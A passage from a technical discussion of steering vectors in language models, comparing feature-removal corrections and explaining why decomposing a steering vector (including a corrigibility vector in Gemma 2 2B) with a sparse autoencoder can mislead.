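| Vector | Success |
|---|---|
| No steering | 37.6% |
| Difference of means | 45.6% |
| Irrelevant features removed | 49.2% |
| Relevant features added | 52.8% |
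| Both changes | 56.4% |

Removing features helped half as much as adding them. With 50 questions per behaviour, the gain from removal was one or two more successful answers for each. Removal also made the text slightly more repetitive. The vectors came from very small samples, where chance differences are common, so a larger corpus might leave less to remove.

Wang and colleagues weight each rejected feature by its average activation in the positive examples rather than the difference between positive and negative examples, which could also distort a style vector. Suppose a food feature averages 10 in positive reviews and 9.9 in negative ones, while a feature for exclamation marks averages 1 in positive reviews and 0 in negative ones. The style vector contains ten times as much of the exclamation feature as the food feature, but the correction would subtract ten times as much of the food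 feature. A correction strong enough to remove the exclamation marks would push answers well away from food. Weighting features by the difference would avoid this.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found that running the vector itself through the autoencoder gives misleading results. They studied a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B. The strongest feature in its decomposition had a weight of 95.04. When they decomposed a vector of zeros, the same feature was strongest, with a weight of 89.06, and the second-strongest feature was also the same. Most of what the decomposition showed would therefore have appeared without the steering vector.

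The problem arises because an autoencoder is trained on complete activations, which include a large offset that all texts share, and its constant terms compensate for this offset. The subtraction that produces a style vector removes the offset, so the constant terms activate features by themselves. Scaling the vector up to the length of an ordinary activation doesn't restore the offset.

Autoencoders also give features only positive weights or zero, while a difference between two averages naturally contains negative ones. Of the features active in the corrigibility examples, 51.2% were more active in the negative examples. The decomposition gives such features a weight of zero or replaces them with unrelated features that point the opposite way. If a negative restaurant vector pushes text away from food, its decomposition might therefore contain no food features.

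Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the positive and negative activations separately, then subtracting the feature weights. Wang and colleagues select their features this way, which avoids the problem with the offset. However, they keep only features that are more active in the positive examples, so their correction would miss a topic that the vector steers away from.

Feature labels can be misleading too. Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025), in *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, show a feature that responds to fish-spawning areas, transmission lines and alimony payments. Deleting a feature because its label mentions an unwanted subject could therefore also remove something else. The researchers can make a model write about medicine, finance or law by strengthening the features that are more active in texts on that subject, but they note that nobody has shown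 that this kind of steering can reliably keep a model away from a topic. Even with accurate labels, a dictionary might have one feature for praise of food and no separate features for the praise and the food. A researcher would then have to either lose part of the positive tone or leave food in the style vector.
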